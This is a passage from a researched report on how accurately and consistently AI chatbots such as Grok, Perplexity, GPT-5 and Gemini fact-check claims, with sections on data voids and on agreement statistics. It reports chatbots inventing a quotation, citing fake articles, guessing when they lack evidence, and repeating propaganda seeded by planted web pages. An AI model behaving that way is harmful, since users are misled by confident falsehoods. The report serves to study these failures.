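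The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the bots' ratings of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. They also measured how often the fact-checkers agreed with one another, which gives a more realistic target for the bots than 100% agreement.

| Comparison, 100 posts | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grok's bot and fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity's bot and fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Grok-4 through the API and fact-checkers | 64% |
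| One fact-checker and another | 64.0% |

Both bots agreed with the fact-checkers significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Rand, a co-author, wrote in a thread that Grok-4's agreement with the fact-checkers was "as good as" their agreement with each other. Someone who tested Grok only through the API would therefore have overestimated how often the bot on X agreed with fact-checkers. The bot has to identify which claim a user means and fit its answer into a public reply, and either could explain part of the gap.

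With only 100 posts, a figure near 55% could easily be off by ten points either way. The revised paper uses a larger sample. Wack and Warren report its main result, that on 188 posts rated by three hired professionals, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. That gap is less than two points, down from nearly ten in February. Grok-3 is the name of a model, so the 57.9% figure may describe the API version and not the bot. Either way, it would be unwise to rely on the February gap alone.

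A model can agree with fact-checkers as often as they agree with each other and still be less reliable, because an agreement rate counts minor and serious disagreements equally. Two fact-checkers may differ mainly on borderline posts, with one choosing "misleading" where the other chooses "false". A model could reach the same rate by agreeing with a fact-checker on the borderline posts and making gross errors on a few easy ones.

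If professionals who work independently agree on about 60% of posts, an independent checker should not be able to match PolitiFact's exact label on 86% or 92% of claims. The comparison is rough because the two studies differ in their posts, labels and people, but it supports the view that the models with summaries were repeating PolitiFact's judgement.

When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the post true and the other called it false, so at least one was wrong. In the remaining third, they differed less sharply. Wack and Warren checked 600 requests with a Perplexity model and found much closer agreement. The model agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, excluding posts that Grok had called mixed or that Perplexity couldn't resolve. Much of the disagreement on X may therefore concern posts that are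 partly true.

Rand reports that Republicans were 59% more likely than Democrats to use Grok for a fact-check, while Democrats were 16% more likely to use Perplexity. Posts by Republicans were about twice as likely as posts by Democrats to be the target of a request, and supporters of both parties asked about them more often. Both bots also rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often, as professional fact-checkers and groups of ordinary people had in earlier studies. The counts alone can't show whether this pattern reflects what each side posts, which posts users choose to question, or a tendency in the bots themselves.

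Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans to find out whether people believe such verdicts. Reading a model's fact-check moved people's beliefs towards its verdict about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies, and presumably this also happens when the verdict is wrong. Participants' responses divided along party lines when they knew that the fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew that it came from Perplexity.

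### GPT-5 and later models

Evidence on newer models is more scattered, and much of it comes from studies that used a model as a tool and also checked its accuracy. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to judge whether sentences from news summaries were consistent with the original articles. On 880 sentences, its labels matched human labels 94% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.91. Two people who separately labelled 269 of these sentences had agreed on 87%. This is a strong result, but GPT-5.5 only had to compare each sentence with an article it was given. It didn't have to search for evidence or decide whether the article was right.

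Small models of this generation can also match people at judging simple facts. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students and GPT-5-nano, a very small version of GPT-5, labelled 200 factual statements on non-political subjects. The model agreed with one student 76.5% of the time and with the other 77.0%. The students agreed with each other only 73.0% of the time, so again no model could have come close to 100% agreement with both.

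For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and researchers from NewsGuard put 30 questions to popular chatbots and search engines. The questions drew on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", in the words of the headline. Because all 30 narratives were false, the test measured only how well the chatbots recognise falsehoods, and a chatbot that denied everything would have passed.

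Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) provide separate figures for true and false claims in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*. They used GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5.4, without web search to rate about 2.6 million posts on X. To validate the method, they ran both models on 2,159 claims that PolitiFact had checked between September 2022 and July 2024. PolitiFact had rated 1,958 of these false or mostly false and 201 true or mostly true.

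The models scored each claim from 0 (not misleading) to 1 (extremely misleading), and the researchers counted every claim above a cut-off as false. The accuracy figures in the table follow from the recall figures and the number of claims in each group. For comparison, the last row shows the results for a program that always answers "false".

| | Recall, false claims | Recall, true claims | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
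|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 92% | 52% | 0.70 | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 66% | 0.73 | 88% |
| Always "false" | 100% | 0% | 0.48 | 91% |

Both models are less accurate than a program that labels every claim false without checking it. They score well above that program on macro F1, and the full model scores higher than the mini version because it recognises more of the true claims. Neither model identifies true claims reliably. When GPT-5.4 placed a claim on the true side of the cut-off, PolitiFact had rated it true or mostly true only about 42% of the time. The 1,958 false claims far outnumber the true ones, so misjudging even a small share of them produces more errors than correct "true" verdicts.

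Some of this weakness comes from the method. The researchers instructed the models to treat missing context and unverified statements as signs of a misleading post. PolitiFact's Mostly True claims need clarification by definition, so a middling score for them is reasonable. The mini model gave even claims rated True an average score of 0.66, compared with 0.37 from the full model. The researchers also set the cut-offs using the same claims they used to measure performance, which tends to inflate the results. With a different cut-off, the models would have recognised more true claims but missed more false ones.

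A model's release date is a poor guide to its accuracy on this task. On 200 posts from X that student assistants had labelled, GPT-5.4 mini reached a macro F1 of 0.73, while the older GPT-4.1 had reached 0.80 on the same posts in an earlier study. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the mini model is built to be cheap and its cut-off was set using PolitiFact's claims.

Low recall on true claims matters more when more of the claims being checked are true. True claims were scarce among PolitiFact's claims, so only about 5% of those that GPT-5.4 mini counted as false were in fact true or mostly true. On X, about half of the posts that people question are accurate, according to Grok's own verdicts. If GPT-5.4 mini had the same recall there, about 34% of its "false" verdicts would be wrong, compared with about 27% for the full model.

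Incorrect fact-checks by a model can leave people worse informed than no fact-check at all. In an experiment reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), participants read political news headlines along with fact-checks by ChatGPT. When ChatGPT wrongly labelled a true headline as false, participants became less likely to believe the headline.

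## Accuracy on new, local and changing facts

PolitiFact took a week to publish its check of Elizabeth Warren's claim about electricity bills. During that week, a chatbot with web search could find news reports about the figure in her claim, some of them wrong, but no fact-check. Checking a claim this new is harder than the tests on PolitiFact's archive, where the verdict was usually already online.

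There is often little written about a new claim, and there may never be much about a local one. Early reports of an event can contradict one another because reporters are still finding out what happened. A model may also rely on what it learned in training, which can be out of date. In 2026, Grok told Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. Its training text probably came from before he took office that January.

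### Questions about the day's news

Chatbots with web search do well on new facts that a news outlet has already reported. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 multiple-choice questions, each with five options, to six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026. A model wrote the questions from articles that the BBC had just published in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0% and GPT-5 85.0%. Without search, the chatbots got only 51% to 61% of the English questions right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

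The main test gave chatbots five answers to choose from, which people asking them questions do not usually do. On one day in April, the researchers also asked the questions without options, and accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. In the main test, 71.5% of the errors occurred because the search found nothing useful, or found a page on the same subject with different details. Many of the failed searches concerned local matters, such as an incident in a village. Only 3.3% of the errors came from misreading the right page.

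The chatbots did much worse when a question contained a small mistake. One question was what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC had reported a figure of 53% but credited it to a different organisation. On 100 such questions, Grok 4 was right 70% of the time and GPT-5 only 19%. This weakness matters for fact-checking because Warren's claim also attached a real figure to the wrong thing. All these models now have successors, which may handle such questions better.

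Longer answers give a chatbot more chances to make mistakes. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. An answer can reach the right conclusion and still get a date wrong, so this figure is not the share of wrong verdicts.

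### How a data void leads to a wrong verdict

A data void is a topic on which good sources are scarce, so a search returns mostly poor ones or nothing. Breaking news creates temporary voids because people search for details before reporters have established them. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the 2017 mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, when false claims blaming left-wing groups were online before any official information. Other voids last for years because journalists never cover the subject.

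By contrast, many outlets have covered the massacre in Bucha, Ukraine, in many languages. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that when NewsGuard asked leading chatbots about the massacre, all except the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity.

A false claim about Taiwan shows how a void can produce a wrong verdict. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, an audit by NewsGuard, asked chatbots whether millions of Taiwanese had signed an online petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. The error probably arises in these steps:

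1. Chinese state media and related websites publish the claim. Few outlets outside Taiwan follow its politics closely enough to contradict them.
2. A user asks about the petition in Mandarin. The search engine looks for pages that match the question, and most of those pages repeat the claim.
3. The model reads several pages that agree. They look like separate reports, although they may all go back to one source. No page says that the petition did not happen, because journalists rarely write about events that did not take place.
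4. The model answers "yes". Vibe, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, said that millions had signed "according to multiple media reports" and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency.

When Lin and Blachez asked the same question in English, Vibe replied that there was no credible evidence of such a petition. The middle steps are inferred, because the auditors could see only the question, the answer and the cited sources. A model can still avoid the error at the third step if it takes into account where the pages got their figures. In NPR's test with NewsGuard, ChatGPT pointed out that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

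Researchers disagree about whether false sources reach chatbots mainly through gaps in reliable coverage or through deliberate seeding. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of their answers. NewsGuard suggested that the network was flooding the web with articles so that language models would learn from them or retrieve them. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested this explanation by asking ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland, for a total of 416 answers.

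Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers (8%), but only four of these used the link to support the claim. All 34 were answers to the ten questions about obscure details that mainstream media had not covered, and none were answers to the three questions about claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked. If coverage made no difference, those three questions would have produced about eight of the 34 citations.

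This supports the data-void explanation, but only weakly, because there were just 13 questions and repeated answers to the same question add little independent evidence. The two explanations overlap, because someone had to write the Pravda stories that filled the gaps. Guerra and colleagues found that a single planted page on a little-covered topic turned up in 31% of answers from three chatbots. When a chatbot used or cited such a page, it gave a warning 26.8% of the time. Wording the question sceptically made little difference.

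### Before and after a fact-check appears

From February 2026, Full Fact's reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models shortly before publishing their fact-check, and again afterwards. In August, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 before publication and six after.

Full Fact did not give the total number of questions, so no error rate can be calculated from the 39 errors. It also counted a mistake only once even when several models made it. At least 27 of the 33 earlier errors involved pictures or videos. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro all said that a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane was real, and Grok said that a video of a fire in Saudi Arabia showed Tel Aviv.

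Some errors concerned ordinary political claims. Grok wrongly denied that Reform UK, a British party, had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales. When asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor over the city's priorities, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly found no reports that he had. But it falsely added that King Charles had expressed concerns about the mayor's policies, and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

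Models often corrected their answers after Full Fact published an article on the claim. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture did so, and Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's article to correct their answers about a fake image of Earth from a space mission. Two other Gemini models continued to call that image real. Grok had invented a quotation from Mamdani before publication, and afterwards it dropped the quotation but made its mistake about the mayor of New York.

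OpenAI and Google objected to the method. Full Fact had used the API, not the apps, and had given the models links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. A model that could not open a link may have guessed what it showed. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. But by then Full Fact had contacted Google about the errors, and Full Fact's articles were probably online for Gemini to find, so the retest is weak evidence of how the website would have answered before publication.

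A community note had the same effect in an earlier case. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* examined about 130,000 of Grok's posts from June 2025. Grok replied 312 times about one AI-generated video of a destroyed airport. Before a note appeared under the post, 31% of the replies said that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Afterward, Grok cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, though it still sometimes called the footage real. In another case, Grok used accurate news reports of strikes on Israel to confirm a fake video of collapsing buildings, even though the reports were not evidence that the video was real.

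Grok can start using new fact-checks quickly. Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking organisation, published 92 checks and reports during the 2026 war between Iran and a US-Israeli coalition. According to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI*, Grok mentioned Factnameh three times on the day before the war began and 147 times on the first day. Some posts wrongly claimed that genuine footage of a bombed school in the Iranian city of Minab came from Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeatedly cited its findings. ASL19 counted mentions but did not assess whether Grok's answers were accurate. Chatbots may also be unable to use some fact-checks, since 14.6% of fact-checking organisations in a survey ASL19 cites block AI companies' web crawlers.

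### Why foreign propaganda can be easier

Chatbots did better in NPR's test. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives, and the researchers wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one worded as if the narrative were true. In July 2026 they put the questions to six chatbots with web search. On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, every chatbot rejected the premise.

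NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it corrected the claim at the start, analysed the evidence accurately and reached the right conclusion. Mixed answers counted as failures. In one of these, Meta AI repeated a false story that Russian sites had attributed to the French magazine *Le Point*, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could not find official confirmation.

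The AI summaries above search results did worse. Google's summaries debunked most of the false narratives they covered, Microsoft Bing's failed to do so most of the time, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. NPR also found that chatbots left a false narrative entirely unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, while the summaries did so more often. Microsoft said that its answers were grounded in search results, so poor results may lead to a poor summary.

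NPR's result is compatible with Full Fact's. NPR put 30 questions to six chatbots, so a success rate of three-quarters means about 45 failures in 180 answers. A list of those failures could look as bad as Full Fact's list of 39 errors. The timing also differed. NPR asked about narratives that NewsGuard had already checked, some of them months old, whereas Full Fact asked before its own article was online.

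NPR's questions also described events in words, while most of Full Fact's errors involved images or videos. NPR tested only false narratives, so its test could not catch models dismissing something real as fake. Full Fact found one such error, when Gemini 3.1 Pro said that real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated. NPR tested the products that the public uses, while Full Fact used the API and included some older models. Neither test shows which of these differences matters most.

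### Language and type of claim

The language of a question affects which sources a chatbot finds. Lin and Blachez tested 11 chatbots on ten false pro-China claims, five about Taiwan and five about the West. The table shows how often the chatbots repeated a claim when answering ordinary questions.

| Subject of the false claim | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| The West | 15% | 25% |
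| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |

The subject mattered more than the language. Even in English, the chatbots repeated claims about Taiwan more than twice as often as claims about the West. Lin and Blachez think this is because foreign media report little local news from Taiwan. With only five claims in each group, one unusually persuasive claim could account for part of the gap. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English than in Mandarin.

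In Suzgun and colleagues' news test, chatbots were 79% accurate in Hindi and 89% to 91% accurate in the other five languages. They wrote fluent Hindi but often used English pages with different facts. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbots gave the 10% to 12% figure from English sources. The researchers sent all the questions from servers in the United States, which may have made English results more likely.

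*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on languages. It tested five models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages, after removing those that depended on images or videos. The models are now old, and none could search the web. GPT-4o was the most accurate, with 73% of its verdicts correct, but it gave no verdict on 43% of the claims, so it judged only about 42% of all the claims correctly. GPT-3.5's error rate ranged from 12.5% in Dutch to 49.9% in Serbian.

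All five models were less accurate on claims that sounded like statements of fact than on claims worded as opinions. GPT-4o's accuracy was 65% on the factual-sounding claims and 79% on the opinion-like ones. Saju and colleagues suggest that the models relied partly on how a claim sounded. The wording of a plain sentence with a figure in it gives few clues to whether it is true, so a model must either have learned the figure or look it up.

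The models did no worse on claims made after their training ended. GPT-4o scored 80% on these newer claims and 73% on older ones. This does not show that it knew about new events, because the newer claims may have included fewer true ones, as recent fact-checks generally do. That would help a model that leans towards "false". Saju and colleagues also mention that companies may have kept updating their models after the official cut-off dates.

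### The cost of guessing

A checker that finds no good evidence can either guess or decline to give a verdict. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. The test has 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and business, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

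| Model and setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort (September 2026) | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort (September 2026) | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort (November 2026) | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | 4% |

The September figures come from Artificial Analysis (2026) and the November figure from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The company removed some of the easier questions in October, so the rise from 51% to 59% may not reflect a change in the models. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and about 12% wrongly, and its figure is calculated from those scores.

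A low rate does not make a model a good checker, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 guesses far more often than the two Gemini models but has the best combined score because it answers more questions correctly.

That advantage shrinks when the questions concern facts that no model could have learned. Suppose a model knows the answers to 79 of 100 questions and guesses wrongly on 57% of the rest. It will give about 12 wrong answers. If it knew only 20 of the answers, perhaps because the questions were about that morning's events in a small town, it would give about 46 wrong answers. If it guessed wrongly on only 4% of the questions it couldn't answer, it would give about three. Web search would reduce the number of unknown facts, but it would help least in a data void, where searches return little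 reliable information.

A wrong guess about a new claim is also harder for the user to notice, because there may be no fact-check or reliable report to contradict it. Yet NewsGuard found that chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions about false news claims in August 2024 and none a year later, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Over the same period, the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

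When a model declines to judge a claim, the user loses less if better evidence is likely to appear within days. Grok did decline in one case that DFRLab examined, a post claiming that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. The post's author had earlier published the same story as an April Fool's joke. Grok consistently replied, more than 170 times, that it could not verify the claim.

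## How disagreement between repeated runs is measured

Grok's replies about the Iranian general were unusually uniform. For many claims, repeated runs return different verdicts. Researchers measure this disagreement in several ways, and the same answers can look stable by one measure and unstable by another.

Suppose someone submits three claims to a chatbot five times each. The verdict scale has five labels, numbered 0 (false), 1 (mostly false), 2 (half true), 3 (mostly true) and 4 (true). The verdicts in this table are invented.

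| Claim | Verdicts in five runs | Unanimous | Pairs of runs that agree | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | Yes | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| B | 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 | No | 4 of 10 | 1 |
| C | 0, 0, 4, 0, 0 | No | 6 of 10 | 4 |

### Simple measures

The simplest measure is the share of claims on which all runs agree, here one in three. Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, use it with three runs per claim and call it consistency. The measure does not distinguish B from C, although B moves between neighbouring labels and C once jumps from false to true. It also does not distinguish one differing run out of five from an even split.

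Pairwise agreement reflects how the runs split. Five runs form ten pairs. For claim B, the three 2s form three matching pairs and the two 3s form one, so 4 of 10 pairs agree. For claim C, the four 0s form six matching pairs, so 6 of 10 agree. The average over the three claims is (1.0 + 0.4 + 0.6) ÷ 3 = 0.67. If two people each asked the chatbot once about the same claim, picked at random from the three, they would get the same verdict 67% of the time. But by this measure C is more stable than B, because a jump across the whole scale counts the same as a move of one step.

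The largest distance between any two verdicts on a claim reverses that order, giving B a score of 1 and C a score of 4. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study by the claim-rating website Lenz, uses this measure to compare five models. It treats a distance of 1 as a difference of nuance and 2 or more as a real dispute. The measure assumes that all steps on the scale are equally large, which the study acknowledges is only approximately true. It also ignores how often the extreme verdict occurs. A claim with the verdicts 0, 4, 0, 4, 0 would score 4, the same as claim C.

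### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff, a communication researcher, developed his alpha to measure how well people agree when they classify texts. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, apply it to repeated runs of one model by treating each run as if it were another person. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives the general formula:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement

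One version measures disagreement as the squared distance between two verdicts, so a gap of four steps counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. For the three claims above, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Observed disagreement is the average squared distance between runs of the same claim. It is 0 for claim A. For B, 6 of the 10 pairs are one step apart, which gives 0.6. For C, 4 of the 10 pairs are four steps apart, which gives 4 × 16 ÷ 10 = 6.4. The average of the three is 2.33.
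2. Expected disagreement is the average squared distance when all 15 verdicts go into one pool, regardless of claim. The pool contains four 0s, three 2s, two 3s and six 4s. Its 105 pairs have squared distances that add up to 594, for an average of 5.66.
3. Alpha is 1 − 2.33 ÷ 5.66 = 0.59.

An alpha of 1 means that runs on the same claim always agree. An alpha of 0 means that two runs on the same claim differ as much as two verdicts drawn at random from the pool of all verdicts. Alpha is negative if they differ more than that.

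Other versions of alpha use other distances. The nominal version counts every disagreement as 1, however far apart the labels are, and gives 0.56 for the three claims.

The ordinal version uses only the order of the labels and does not assume equal steps between them. It measures the distance between two labels by counting the verdicts in the pool that lie between them, plus half of those at each end, and then squares the result. Before squaring, the distance between 2 and 3 is half of the three 2s plus half of the two 3s, or 2.5. The distance between 0 and 4 is half of the four 0s, all five of the 2s and 3s, and half of the six 4s, or 10. A jump from false to true therefore counts 16 times as much as a move from half true to mostly true, as before, though the ratio would differ in other data. Ordinal alpha for the three claims is 0.60.

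The versions give similar results here, but they can differ widely when most disagreements are between neighbouring labels. In an example from *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007), five people rated 40 newspaper articles on how strong a political challenger appeared, from "sure loser" to "likely winner". Ordinal alpha was 0.76 and nominal alpha was 0.48, because most disagreements were by only one step.

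Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa are common measures in studies of fact-checking. Cohen's kappa compares two raters, or two runs, and estimates how much they would agree by chance from how often each uses each label. Fleiss' kappa allows more than two raters and estimates chance agreement from all the raters' labels combined, but it treats all disagreements as equally serious. Krippendorff's alpha works even when some verdicts are missing, which is useful when a model sometimes returns a reply that the software cannot read.

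### What counts as a good alpha

Researchers conventionally treat data as reliable if alpha is at least 0.80, good enough for tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.80, and unreliable if it is lower. *MÖVE* (2026), a test of language models for the German public sector, applies these thresholds to models that grade answers. When several models graded the factual correctness of answers to questions, alpha was 0.68, just above the lower threshold. For summaries it was 0.55.

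The thresholds are rules of thumb, and whether a result passes can depend on the version of alpha. In a worked example by Krippendorff, the same data have a nominal alpha of 0.74, an ordinal alpha of 0.82 and a squared-distance alpha of 0.85, so only the nominal alpha misses the upper threshold. Alpha is also uncertain when it is estimated from a small sample. Hayes and Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, calculated from 40 articles, has a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.81, so an alpha from three claims is useful only as an illustration.

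Alpha can be high even when verdicts often change between runs. If the one differing verdict on claim C were 1 instead of 4, squared-distance alpha would rise from 0.59 to 0.94, far above the upper threshold. But two of the three claims would still get different verdicts in different runs, and pairwise agreement would stay at 0.67.

Alpha also depends on which claims are in the test. The next table shows two invented tests in which a checker twice labels each of 100 claims as true or false.

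| | Mostly false claims | Balanced claims |
|---|---|---|
| False in both runs | 90 | 45 |
| True in both runs | 0 | 45 |
| True in one run, false in the other | 10 | 10 |
| Pairwise agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Alpha | −0.05 | 0.80 |

The checker changes its verdict on one claim in ten in both tests, but alpha is below zero in one and reaches the upper threshold in the other. Haldar and Hockenmaier explain why. If 95% of all verdicts are "false", two independent runs will agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of claims, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

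Readers of a study need both the agreement rate and alpha. Someone who asks about a claim in the first test has a 90% chance of getting the same verdict the next time. But the checker never rated the same claim true twice, so its "true" verdicts appear to be random. Tests built from published fact-checks contain few true claims, so their alphas will tend to be lower than those from a balanced test, even if the checker changes its verdicts equally often.

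### Why the number of runs matters

Each additional run may produce a different verdict, so adding runs can only lower the share of unanimous claims or leave it unchanged. This can be seen in the three claims by taking every possible set of two, three or four of the five runs and counting how often the set is unanimous. For claim C, 4 of the 10 possible sets of three runs leave out the one differing verdict and are therefore unanimous.

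| Runs per claim | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 40% | 60% | 67% |
| 3 | 100% | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33% |

The same chatbot would be "50% consistent" in a study with three runs and "33% consistent" in a study with five. The gap can be larger with ten runs. If a checker chooses between two labels and returns its usual label 90% of the time on every claim, all runs will agree on 73% of claims with three runs, 59% with five and 35% with ten.

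No formula converts a three-run figure into a ten-run figure, because the result depends on how the instability is spread over the claims. A second checker might never change its verdict on half the claims and return its usual label about 76% of the time on the rest. Over three runs it would be unanimous on 73% of claims, the same as the first checker, but over ten runs it would be unanimous on 53%, compared with 35% for the first. A researcher who has the individual verdicts from ten runs can calculate the three-run figure exactly, by averaging over all sets of three as in the table, which is one reason to publish every run and not just a summary.

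The largest distance has the same problem, since an extra run can increase it but never reduce it. Extra runs make pairwise agreement and alpha more precise without systematically raising or lowering them. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried up to ten runs per item and found no significant change in alpha, so they used three.

### What consistency says about accuracy

In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff distinguishes stability, replicability and accuracy. Stability means that one person classifies the same text the same way again, replicability means that different people working independently reach the same result, and accuracy means that the result matches a trusted standard. Consistency between a model's runs is a form of stability, which he regards as the weakest evidence that data can be trusted.

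A model's results can be stable across repeated runs without being replicable by another model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored other models' answers for how well-behaved they were. It gave 94% of the answers the same score in all three runs, but alpha between its scores and a second model's was only 0.627.

If two runs on the same claim give different verdicts, at least one must be wrong, so inconsistency proves that a checker makes errors. It also gives a minimum error rate without any reference verdicts. If a share *d* of all pairs of runs disagree, the average error rate is at least *d* ÷ 2. For example, a checker whose runs disagree in 20% of pairs gets at least 10% of its verdicts wrong. Madani, Pennock and Flake (2004) used the same reasoning to estimate errors from the disagreement between two separately trained models. The bound still holds with more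 than two labels, but it is looser because both verdicts in a disagreeing pair can then be wrong.

The bound sets a minimum for the share of wrong verdicts but no maximum. In the three-claim example, a third of the pairs disagree, so at least 17% of the verdicts must be wrong. The true minimum is 20%, because even if the most common verdict on each claim is correct, two runs of B and one of C are wrong, or 3 of the 15. But if the correct verdict is 0 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C, all 15 are wrong. Even perfect agreement does not show whether the verdicts are accurate, as in the earlier example of a checker that rated Warren's claim Half True every time.

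Ghafoor and colleagues gave models 84 false claims that misrepresented scientific studies, along with the full text of each study. With detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 returned the same verdict on every claim in all three runs. It rejected 44.6% of the claims but accepted 38.6% as correct, and for most of the rest it answered that there was not enough information.

GPT-5 was less consistent on the same task but more accurate. Its runs all agreed on 72.6% of the claims, so at least 18% of its pairs of runs disagreed and at least 9% of its verdicts had to be wrong. Inconsistency revealed only part of the error, because 25% of the verdicts were actually wrong. When the researchers replaced the full studies with selected passages, GPT-5's consistency rose to 95.2%, while the share of claims it correctly called incorrect fell from 74.6% to 69.0%. With only 84 claims, that fall could be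 due to chance, but there is no sign that the more consistent version was more accurate.

A developer can also make a model consistent without making it more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three models judge whether summaries were faithful to the original articles, then repeated the test with sampling switched off, so that each model always gave the same output. Accuracy, averaged over the two labels, fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points.

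In some settings, disagreement is a better guide to accuracy than the bound suggests. AIhub's *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (2022) describes experiments in which the disagreement between two separately trained classifiers was close to their error rate. Applying this result to repeated runs of a chatbot would be risky, because runs of one model share everything it learned, including its mistakes, while separately trained models can learn different things from their data.

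### Why repeated runs are not new observations

A researcher who submits 100 claims to a model ten times each gets 1,000 verdicts, but these contain far less information about accuracy than verdicts on 1,000 different claims. If the model gets a claim wrong in the first run, it will probably get it wrong in the other nine.

The within-claim correlation, *r*, measures how strongly runs of the same claim resemble one another in being right or wrong. It is 0 if knowing the result of one run doesn't help to predict the next, and 1 if all runs of a claim are right or all are wrong. (Alpha, calculated on "right" and "wrong" instead of the verdicts themselves, gives an estimate of it.) The effective sample size is the number of independent verdicts that would give an equally precise estimate of accuracy:

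effective sample size = claims × runs ÷ (1 + (runs − 1) × *r*)

Ten runs on each of 100 claims produce 1,000 verdicts. If the correlation between runs on the same claim is 0.8, the effective sample size is 1,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 1,000 ÷ 8.2, or about 122 independent verdicts. The table applies this to a checker that is right 60% of the time.

| Test | Verdicts | Effective sample size | 95% margin of error |
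|---|---|---|---|
| 100 claims, one run each | 100 | 100 | ±9.6 points |
| 100 claims, ten runs each | 1,000 | 122 | ±8.7 points |
| 1,000 claims, one run each | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±3.0 points |

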